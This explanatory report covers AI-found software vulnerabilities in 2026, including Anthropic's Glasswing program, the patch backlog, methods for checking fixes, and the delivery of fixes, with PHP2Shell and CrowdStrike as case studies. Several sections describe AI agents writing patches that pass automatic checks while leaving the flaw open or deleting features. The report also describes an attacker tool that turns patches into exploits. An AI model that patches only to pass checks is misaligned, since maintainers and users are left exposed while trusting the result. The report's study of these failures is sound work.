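On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which made Claude Mythos Preview available to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic had held the model back from general release for fear of misuse. It reported that after a month these partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Several told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further members in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

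Outsiders can't check most of this work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco may find and patch flaws in their own products without any of it appearing in Anthropic's public figures. Those figures cover only open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the model had produced 23,019 candidates (unchecked crashes or suspected flaws) and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these 6,202 and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

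The 90.6% is impressive but covers only about one in thirteen candidates, all from the group the model considered serious. The 75 patches are also a poor early measure, because most maintainers were still well within the customary 90 days. Anthropic thought the count was also low because it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without an announcement, and because even its "relatively slow" pace of reporting was adding to an overloaded system. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the ones taking longest.

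Later figures allow a better test. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for all severity levels in May, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives them for November.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
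| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic added about 150 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and some of those will be false alarms. Recent reports are also still within their 90 days, but that explains only part of the backlog. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

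Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that defenders fix whatever they find now matters a great deal. If defenders of the program with 100 flaws fix only 12% of the flaws they find, an attacker has about ten usable flaws when each side has found ten, 47 when each has found 50, and 88 when each has found all 100. The attacker's total never falls as both sides find more, and algebra shows that the same is true whenever defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find. In that case, faster searching by both sides favors attackers at every level, and a defender who wants to reach saturation has to spend on repair.

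The 12% should rise as maintainers work through the reports. Anthropic keeps the details of the flaws in the backlog private, so attackers don't automatically know about them. But an attacker with a model as good as Mythos can search for the same flaws. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months.

### What the critics found

In his September audit, Garrity examined Anthropic's *ledger*, a public list of the flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings were on the ledger, which marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. He also found that Claude overstated severity. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. By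 November, VulnCheck counted just 15 more fixes and nearly 12,000 more findings, and called the result a "staggering failure".

Some of this criticism goes too far. The dashboard counted 629 flaws that maintainers had patched, while the ledger marked only 217 as fixed, and VulnCheck used the lower number. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, prefers the higher one and adds that VulnCheck sells its own products. Anthropic still has to explain the mismatch, which Garrity had noticed in September, when the two figures were 421 and 202. Anthropic had not answered questions about the November audit when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) was published.

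The dispute over how many findings are real is partly about what "real" means. Anthropic's rate, 94.2% in November, covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also counts a finding as real if somebody had already reported it, or if the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. A firm can confirm that a program crashes, but the maintainer decides whether the crash matters. For a maintainer with little time, the useful number is the share of reports that lead to a change in the code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

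Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, was suspicious for a different reason. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. One reader replied that Schneier could not know this either without the missing data. The Arizona State results give Schneier some support, because older models with a good workflow found more kernel flaws than the press had credited to Mythos. The six-flaw test is evidence against him, but it used flaws linked to Mythos, which gave Mythos an advantage.

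Anthropic withholds the details under the usual rules of coordinated disclosure, but the ledger partly answers Schneier's objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once the details are out, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. A hash can't show that a flaw is serious, and the details become public only when the disclosure period ends.

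VulnCheck also argues that the danger is overblown. It studied 1,061 flaws found with AI help and could confirm attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3%, which The Next Web reports is about the rate for all flaws. Only two of 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic have come under attack. These figures are reassuring about public flaws, but they are weak evidence about the thousands of reported flaws that are still secret. The rate could also be low because defenders found and patched the flaws in time.

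### Why repair has not become cheap

Some organizations have fixed flaws about as fast as AI has found them. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Companies using a scanning tool sold by Anthropic patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from open source to these companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Mozilla develops Firefox itself, so its engineers could judge a report, change the code and release the fix without having to persuade an outsider, and it can update users' browsers automatically.

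Volunteer maintainers have to fit the same work around everything else. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg saying in May that curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He thought the reports' quality was "way higher than ever before", and a credible report takes longer to deal with than obvious nonsense. He was working more hours than ever, and his wife had begun to worry. Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow its reporting, which suggests that curl was not unusual.

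Assessing reported vulnerabilities takes up maintainers' time. In November, curl received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg entered each claim separately in the project's public tracker and spread the work over several days to spare his team. The maintainers then had to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from each one. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it described.

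Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something wrong, which is a good record for a bug scanner. Stenberg nevertheless says the reports use the word "vulnerability" far too readily. Many included a suggested patch, and a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

AI has made flaws easy to find because a search needs little knowledge of any one project. Anthropic can run the same model on a thousand programs at once, and a crash is an easy sign that the search has found a possible flaw. Whether the crash matters depends on how people use the program, what its documentation promises and which inputs an attacker can control. Often only a few people know all of this. They also have to choose a fix that doesn't break other people's software, and the PHP team was stuck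 on that step for months. AI models can draft the code, but maintainers also have to read the drafts until they can check fixes automatically.

In October, Anthropic opened a service that lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. It had reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws and said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". By then, according to Poireault, it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once. By November the dashboard's count of direct reports had fallen to 3,225, because many had turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's other findings. Maintainers had probably spent time on well over a thousand reports of flaws that Anthropic had already reported to them.

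Since October 26, curl's maintainers have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that more volunteers will help assess and fix them. This lets attackers see the flaws earlier, a risk the team accepts only because the flaws are minor.

Other efforts try to sort the reports before they reach maintainers. *Athena*, a coalition of two dozen companies, removes duplicates and sends reports in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The Linux Foundation has set up a similar group, Akrites, with a shared incident response team. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work. Credits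 pay for computing, which helps with drafting patches but doesn't provide more time from people who know the code.

Athena also plans to rebuild affected programs as hardened versions before anyone announces the flaws. That would protect its users sooner but carries the same risk as the early release of the PHP fix, which the PHP Foundation blamed on Chainguard, the company that leads Athena.

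## Checking that a fix works

An AI model can write a plausible patch for a few dollars, but checking whether the patch works costs much more. In *SoK*, a study of an automated repair competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents write patches for 63 known flaws, which cost $341 in model fees. Of these patches, 110 passed every automatic test, but two reviewers checked those by hand and rejected 46. The review took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per patch.

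Writing patches faster speeds up repair only so far, because each patch still has to be checked. If writing a patch takes an hour and checking it takes three, a model that writes instantly cuts the job from four hours to three. In the queue model of Cosandal and colleagues, the patching rate μ accounts for checking, so slow checks keep μ low however fast patches are written. Careless checks raise the apparent μ but leave flaws open.

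### Stopping the attack and breaking nothing

A patch has to stop the attack and leave everything else working. Deleting the vulnerable feature does only the first. For example, one AI agent asked to fix an overflow in the network-analysis library nDPI removed the whole block of code that read details of encrypted connections.

In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 24.8% of AI-written security patches passed both the functional and security tests, and 51.4% failed both. The most dangerous were the 10.3% that passed all the functional tests but left the flaw open, because an automated release process would have released them. For flaws in permissions, that share was 35%. Giving the wrong person access doesn't crash a program, which may be why these mistakes are hard to notice.

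People make such mistakes too. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective: 7% don't fully fix the flaw and 5% introduce a new one. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in three widely used Python projects, PyYAML, Pillow and Django. The first PyYAML fix still let attackers run their own code.

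### Rerunning the exploit

The simplest check is to run the same exploit against the patched program. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the exploit must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. The last step rules out other reasons for the failure, such as a change in the test machine. But the check covers only one attack, and an attacker can try a variation.

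*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that passed this check and left the flaw in place. The flaw was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language that translates a program into simpler instructions and then runs them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the translator should bundle them into a list, but a wrong number in one condition sometimes made it skip this step. The part of mruby that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have.

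The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list. That stopped the sample attack, but a similar call on a different type of data still caused the bad read. If the first argument was a list, the program carried on with the wrong arguments and gave a wrong answer without an error message.

Agents often patch the place where a program crashes because the crash report points there. On an older benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 sol passed the exploit check on 97% of tasks. In 92 of those tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside the crash path, but the agent changed code on the crash path in 64% of them.

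### Regression tests

Most large projects keep a set of *regression tests*, examples with known correct results that developers run after every change. A patch that passes them may still have broken something that no example covers. Zhang and colleagues examined one patch that stopped a crash in an image library but, in a case no test covered, gave some images the wrong colors at the edges, because the conversion uses neighboring pixels that the patch mishandled.

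Running more tests helps a little. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 AI-written patches for ordinary bugs, all of which had passed the tests in a standard benchmark. Running every test the projects' developers had written showed that 68 of the patches were wrong.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many random inputs and watching for crashes. To check a patch, it helps to start from the known exploit and vary it. Shen and colleagues did this for ten minutes per flaw and typically found 33 new inputs that caused the same crash, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing in the same time.

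*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains why a researcher who had spent twelve years on mathematical proofs about software switched to fuzzing. Fuzzing works on programs with millions of lines and finds bugs that developers want to fix. It can't show that no bugs remain, because the next input might cause a failure. A fuzzer also needs a way to recognize failures. A crash is easy to detect, but wrong colors in an image are not. The problem of working out the correct output is known as the *oracle problem*.

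### Comparison with a reference version

If a correct version of the program exists, testers can use it as the oracle by running it and the patched version on the same harmless inputs and looking for differences. Shen and colleagues added this comparison to the other checks and tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Each row of the table adds to the checks in the row above.

| Checks a patch had to pass | Best agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 sol) | Average of 11 agents |
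|---|---|---|
| The original exploit no longer works | 97% | 83% |
| Nor do the variants found by fuzzing | 82% | 66% |
| Harmless inputs give the same output as the reference version, and regression tests pass | 59% | 45% |

Nearly half of the patches that stopped the exploit when it was rerun were still bad. Comparing outputs caught 18 of Codex's patches that had passed every other check, and a manual review confirmed that all 18 were faulty.

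These percentages are probably lower than they would be for everyday flaws. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed, and altered the surrounding code so that models could not reuse a fix from their training data. On the older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches closely matched the developers' own. GPT-5.6 sol also already has a stronger successor, GPT-6 sol.

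Comparing patched software with a correct version can still miss incomplete fixes. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left the cause partly unfixed. A maintainer dealing with a new flaw also has no correct version to compare against. They can compare with the old, vulnerable version, but this also flags the changes the patch is supposed to make.

The fix used as a reference for checking patches may itself be wrong. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26% of 6,080 AI-written patches fixed their flaw cleanly. AI models graded the patches, using the maintainers' fixes as the answer key. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, uses the study's own paper to show that the grades matched those of human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. The answer key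 for one Linux flaw contained a bug that the kernel's maintainers corrected in the next change. The AI models reproduced that bug in 248 patches, and the graders noticed it in 24 of them. The 26% figure is therefore unreliable, and for the Linux flaw the grading errors made the patches look better than they were.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of fully automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist's system had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws without human help, using $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including curl and the network tool Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the models could not have been trained on them.

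The competition awarded up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that triggered a flaw. Both awards shrank over time, to half their value at the deadline. A patch counted only if it stopped every triggering input that any team or the organizers had found for that flaw. The organizers also multiplied each score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while a team lost 6% if it was right half the time and 13% if it was right 40% of the time. The penalty was still enough to drop the security firm Theori out of second place.

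In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The total of 63 comes from a correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA's early summary, given in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, wrongly put the total at 70, which made the shares 77% and 61%. The main text of DARPA's article still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams found, but that share would be 80%. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%.

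The final covered 54 million lines of code. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, and all the patches were for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of which teams had patched.

These are impressive results for 2025, but the scoring relied on automatic checks. The 46 bad patches that Zhang and colleagues rejected had also passed automatic checks, though they came from two simpler agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of them put a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself, and one introduced a memory leak. Some of the 43 successes may have similar faults.

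### Formal proof

A *formal proof* covers every possible input, not just the ones tested. Somebody writes a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do, and then a series of logical steps showing that the code always does it. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step.

For decades, proving code correct took too much work for most software. The best-known verified system is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and around 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 for each line of code. When the seL4 team added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year. A proof that takes that much work to update is little use when defenders are racing to patch before attackers exploit a flaw. Engineers at Amazon, which uses a more automated kind of verification, reported that small, seemingly unrelated edits could stop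 verified code from passing, and that this had delayed releases.

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Donaldson describes the models of late 2025 as a step change, and notes that nobody has to trust the models, because the proof checker rejects any faulty step. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. The model also proved 217 lemmas that verify parts of the Rust programming language's standard library. Experts had already worked out the statements to prove, and the model may have seen some of their proofs.

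Building verified software from the ground up is harder. In *Vero* (2026), AI agents worked on whole verified code repositories and fully succeeded in 82 of 344 runs. They settled on the code early and spent the rest of their time on the proofs. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving a system the size of seL4 would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees. The calculation multiplies 70,000 to 140,000 proof steps by $12.60, the average cost per problem for an earlier AI system. This assumes that seL4's steps are about as hard as benchmark problems and that the AI can prove every one. If the estimate is roughly right, the price is reasonable for code that millions of machines share but far too high for most other programs. Prices are falling. *ProofCoder* (2026) raised the share of successful proofs from 47% to 60% at about half the cost of earlier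 systems.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) gives an example from the plotting library matplotlib, which cut off parts of some histograms because it miscalculated the edges of the plot. The paper's specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second condition, a program that drew an enormous frame around a tiny histogram could still be proved to meet the specification.

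Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real bug reports. A formal check found errors in about a quarter of the patches that had passed every test. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85% to 95%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The usual fault was that a specification covered only part of the required behavior.

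Other gaps are harder to see. The verification tools worked on their own versions of each patch, some in different programming languages, so the researchers had to check that each version matched the real code. They also assumed certain facts about code the patch didn't touch. They checked both the matches and the assumptions by running the code on large numbers of generated inputs, so even these proofs depend partly on fuzzing. A specification of a server's answers also doesn't cover how long the server takes to give them, and that timing can be enough to leak a secret.

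### When a machine can do the repairing

With a fast and reliable check, it hardly matters who wrote the patch. A machine can produce many attempts, throw away the failures and install one that passes. Suppose 30% of a model's patches are correct, and a check accepts all the correct ones and a fifth of the bad ones. Of 100 patches, 30 good ones and 14 bad ones pass, so about a third of the accepted patches are bad. If the check accepts only 1% of bad patches, that share drops to about 2%. With this stricter check, about 92% of accepted patches would be good even if the model were right only 10% of the time.

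Spending more on the model is a poor substitute for better checks. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, the best agent's success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. The agent seldom reached the spending limit because it usually stopped with a patch that passed the checks available to it.

If checking is slow, finished patches have to wait. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier notes that large organizations test an update before installing it, because one that breaks their systems could do more harm than the flaw it fixes. He thinks AI could speed this up by testing updates on a copy of the organization's systems, but he isn't confident that patching will keep pace with the discovery of flaws. Some fields have no such copy, so a vaccine, for example, has to go through clinical trials in people.

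Sometimes the correct result is unclear. In the audit of 877 patches, comparison with the developers' own fixes flagged 260 as suspicious. Reviewers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Such cases can arise because the bug report doesn't specify what the program should do, or because the developers' fix changed something by accident. The PHP team had a different problem with its use-after-free flaws. Better tests could have shown how many websites one fix would break, but the team would still have had to decide whether that was worse than giving attackers a new way to crash servers.

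## Delivering the fix: who can change every copy

A patch that passes every check still has to be installed on the machines that need it. On October 21, 2026, the PHP Foundation had a patch for PHP2Shell but could not install it on anyone's server, while web hosts could install it on theirs. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a status notice from one host, DreamHost, which had updated its entire network within about a day without its customers having to do anything. Across all PHP installations, almost none had the patch after twelve hours.

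### Who has to act

A company that runs a program on its own servers, such as a webmail provider, can change it once and give every user the new version on their next visit. It can also keep its code private, so attackers may never notice that anything changed. A web host can likewise update PHP on its customers' sites, but PHP's code is public, so attackers can see what changed.

Browsers, phones and much security software fetch their own updates. The maker decides when to send them, and the owner only has to stay online and occasionally restart. Delivery is slower when updates have to go through other companies first. Apple sends new software directly to iPhones, and by its own count about two-thirds of all iPhones were running iOS 26 in February 2026, five months after its release. Android updates go from Google to the phone makers, who adapt them to their own models. Android 16 had reached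 fewer than one in ten devices after six months. Apple and Google also send security fixes to older versions, so an urgent fix can spread faster than these figures suggest.

Companies often choose to have staff decide when to install updates. Staff try the update on a few machines, check that the payroll system still works, and wait for a quiet night to restart everything. Many have no timetable for this. The UK government found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks (cited in Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*).

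Firewalls and remote-access gateways are called *network edge devices* because they sit between an organization's network and the internet. Updating one usually interrupts everyone's connection, so administrators put it off. Attackers can reach these devices from anywhere, and owners generally can't install security software on them to detect intruders.

Some equipment no longer gets updates. During the PHP emergency, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria pointed out that twelve-year-old home routers, storage boxes and many office appliances contain PHP. Their owners can't simply install the PHP Foundation's release. The maker has to build it into its own update, and many makers stopped doing that years ago. Sanabria considered such devices low risk as long as outsiders can't reach them.

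| Route | Who has to act | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| Website on a shared host | The host | DreamHost's whole network in about a day |
| iPhone | Apple, then the owner | About two-thirds on a new major version after five months |
| Android device | Google, the phone's maker, then the owner | Fewer than one in ten after six months |
| Company software | Staff who test and schedule the update | Median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw already under attack (Verizon, 2026) |
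| Network edge device | An administrator who can interrupt the connection | Median of 32 days, with about 54% of flaws fully fixed (Verizon, 2025) |
| Equipment without a supplier | Somebody who replaces it or disconnects it | No fix arrives |

These speeds measure different things, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

### What attackers learn from a patch

Programmers usually change as little as possible when they fix a flaw, so comparing the old code with the new leads almost directly to the flaw. Developing a working exploit from there used to take a skilled person days or weeks, and owners came to expect that much time to install the fix.

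Open-source projects give attackers even more time, because their developers often discuss a fix in public before any user can install it. Google Chrome, for example, takes most of its code from a public project. In 2023 Google reported that fixes were reaching users an average of about 15 days after appearing in that code, down from 35. It then began releasing security updates every week.

Attackers have since automated the work. In November, Google's threat researchers and Mandiant announced that they had found a tool that turned newly released patches into exploits and launched them with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). They found it on a server its operator had left exposed (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*). The discovery doesn't establish how often the tool succeeded, but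 the attacker in the PaperCut campaign had worked from a patch in much the same way and broken into hundreds of servers.

An attacker may not need the finished patch. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, reported that his website was receiving probes for a type of flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a fix for discussion in August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Normally, the developers would have had a week or two to prepare the release. Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

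One website's logs are weak evidence, since automated scanners constantly probe every site and some of those visits may have been coincidence. The experiment with the agents is more worrying, although Madhavapeddy knows the code far better than most attackers would.

Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every week. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, about 5% of machines are still vulnerable when they finish. If they need five days, 61% are, and if they need four hours, 98% are. Even if owners patched half of the remaining machines every day, 89% would still be vulnerable after four hours. To get that down to 10%, owners would have to halve the number of vulnerable machines every 72 minutes, which is far faster than any process that waits for a person to approve each update.

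### The PHP release

In August 2026, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advised projects to announce only the date of a coming security release, and never the affected component, symptom or versions, because such hints are dangerous. The foundation was already keeping PHP2Shell secret.

News of the flaws began to leak two days before the planned release. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the leak to about 15:00 UTC on October 20, when the public identifiers of the two flaws began circulating online. The identifiers were only catalog numbers, but they confirmed that there were flaws to look for.

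A few people did the rest of the work. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) features Daniel Scherzer, who submitted the code changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), citing the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives the release time as 13:40 UTC on October 21, less than 23 hours after the leak.

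Attackers were faster. Amazon's decoy servers recorded exploit attempts from about 02:00 UTC that day, eleven hours after the leak and nearly twelve before the patch. More arrived over the next six hours, apparently from several attackers. This fits the idea that a rumor is enough, but some of the attackers could have learned from Calif's video or Chainguard's early release.

Many organizations protected themselves by taking servers offline, including governments across Europe and Japanese banks (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The security company Malwarebytes, quoted by Tsai, said that websites in maintenance mode that day might be down as a precaution. Others tried changing PHP's settings. The developer Vincent Schmalbach suggested turning off upload progress tracking and blocking forms that upload files. Gina Peter Banyard, one of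 PHP's core developers, responded to a similar suggestion by saying that patching was the only real protection.

On October 22, German, Dutch and Japanese officials still knew of no successful attempt to exploit the flaws. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said they were harder to exploit than expected. One appears only if a request reaches PHP's memory limit at a precise moment. In the other, an error during one request damages a later request that the same worker process handles. An attacker can arrange this on a quiet test server, but on a busy site other visitors' requests keep coming between the two.

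A decoy run by a Perplexity researcher eventually recorded a successful attack, and on October 25 the security company Dream found traces of a campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government. (Corvin puts the number at 24 and calls them firewalls.) Dream thought the attackers were Chinese and had used AI. They had combined PHP2Shell with an operating system exploit. In late October, Sanabria still found that none of the public exploits worked, but warned that criminals often have working ones that never become public.

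Owners who had installed the October patch had to patch again four weeks later. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes another flaw of the same severity that became public two days after the October release. It was in the upload-tracking feature that Schmalbach had recommended switching off, and owners had no official fix for it until November 19. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the release that day closed seven critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

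### Embargoes and staged release

If a rumor is enough to start a search, an embargo works only while outsiders don't suspect there is anything to find. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 recipients has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is 61%. With 200 recipients, it is 13%. The foundation still had good reason to include many hosts and distributors, because each could protect a large number of servers on the first day. An embargo probably does the most good when it is short and includes only those who can update many machines themselves.

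According to a summary by a reader of Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy suggested that open-source projects could write security fixes in private and release updates continuously, while the companies that deliver web traffic filter attacks in the meantime. Working in private shuts out volunteers who might have caught a mistake, and continuous releases help only people who install each update promptly. None of this would have shortened the months in which the PHP team couldn't agree on a fix. The foundation calls that delay a "structural failure" and has begun letting the team decide by majority instead of consensus.

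Companies also stage a release to limit the damage from a bad patch. They send it to perhaps 1% of machines, watch for trouble, then send it to more. If they spread the release evenly over a week and attackers can exploit the flaw within four hours, about 98% of machines are still unpatched when the attacks can begin. Stages of an hour or two would still catch many bad patches, since a patch that crashes computers usually does so immediately. But they would miss a patch that slowly corrupts data, and might miss one that fails only when the month-end accounts run.

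### What central control costs

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives small data files describing new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent one of these files to its customers all at once. The file made Falcon look for 21 values in a list of only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The automated checker that should have caught the error had a bug.

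CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike could not fix many of the machines with another remote update, because they crashed before they could download it. Staff had to start them by hand in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file. It took about six days to get 97% of the affected systems running again.

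Customers could choose to delay new versions of Falcon, but that setting didn't cover the data files. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty data file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead. The company has since adopted staged releases for these files too. But to beat an exploit that takes four hours to build, defenders would need to deliver fixes at roughly the speed that made the outage so bad.

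An attacker who gets into an update channel has the same reach as the vendor. In 2020, hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Customers who had put off updating avoided the back door. The hackers then chose a smaller number of the affected customers to spy on, including nine US federal agencies.

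Cases like this give people a good reason to wait. In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten recent attacks on open-source packages and found that eight were noticed in less than a week, so he recommended waiting several days before installing any new version. But PaperCut's customers had only four and a half days before the main attack. The usual compromise is to install security fixes at once and let routine updates wait, though this fails if an attacker labels a malicious update as an urgent security fix.

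Owners who rely on a vendor for fixes also depend on the vendor's business decisions and on what governments allow. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of computers still ran it. In 2024 the US government barred the Russian security company Kaspersky from sending updates to American customers. Before the ban took effect, Kaspersky used its update channel to replace its antivirus program with another company's on many customers' computers, which surprised some owners.

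### Organizations that install last

Murphy and Stone call companies that patch slowly, run old software and have few security staff *trailing-edge organizations*. They argue that these companies have often behaved rationally, because skilled attackers were scarce and had time to pursue only the most rewarding of many vulnerable targets. A small manufacturer could neglect its updates for years without harm. Waiting also let other companies discover the bad patches first.

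AI weakens the first of these protections because it makes each attack cheaper. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $10,000, making it worth $500 on average. The attack would lose money if it took a day of an expert's time costing $1,000, but if an AI agent could do it for $20, the firm would be worth attacking, as would thousands like it. Murphy and Stone also expect exploits to arrive sooner, so a slow company would still be too slow even if it caught up with today's best defenders.

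The PaperCut campaign partly supports this. Schools made up nearly half of the victims, and few attackers would have worked through them one by one. But it is a single campaign, and Murphy and Stone's broader claim about the economy rests mainly on surveys and reasoning about incentives. They expect many companies to invest only after an attack hurts them. Companies also have little reason to count the harm that falls on others, such as customers whose records leak.

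Better tools may eventually help even these companies. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects developers to use AI to make new code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous transition. That transition will last much longer for a company that keeps its software for fifteen years than for Google.

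### Deadlines, early access and stopgaps

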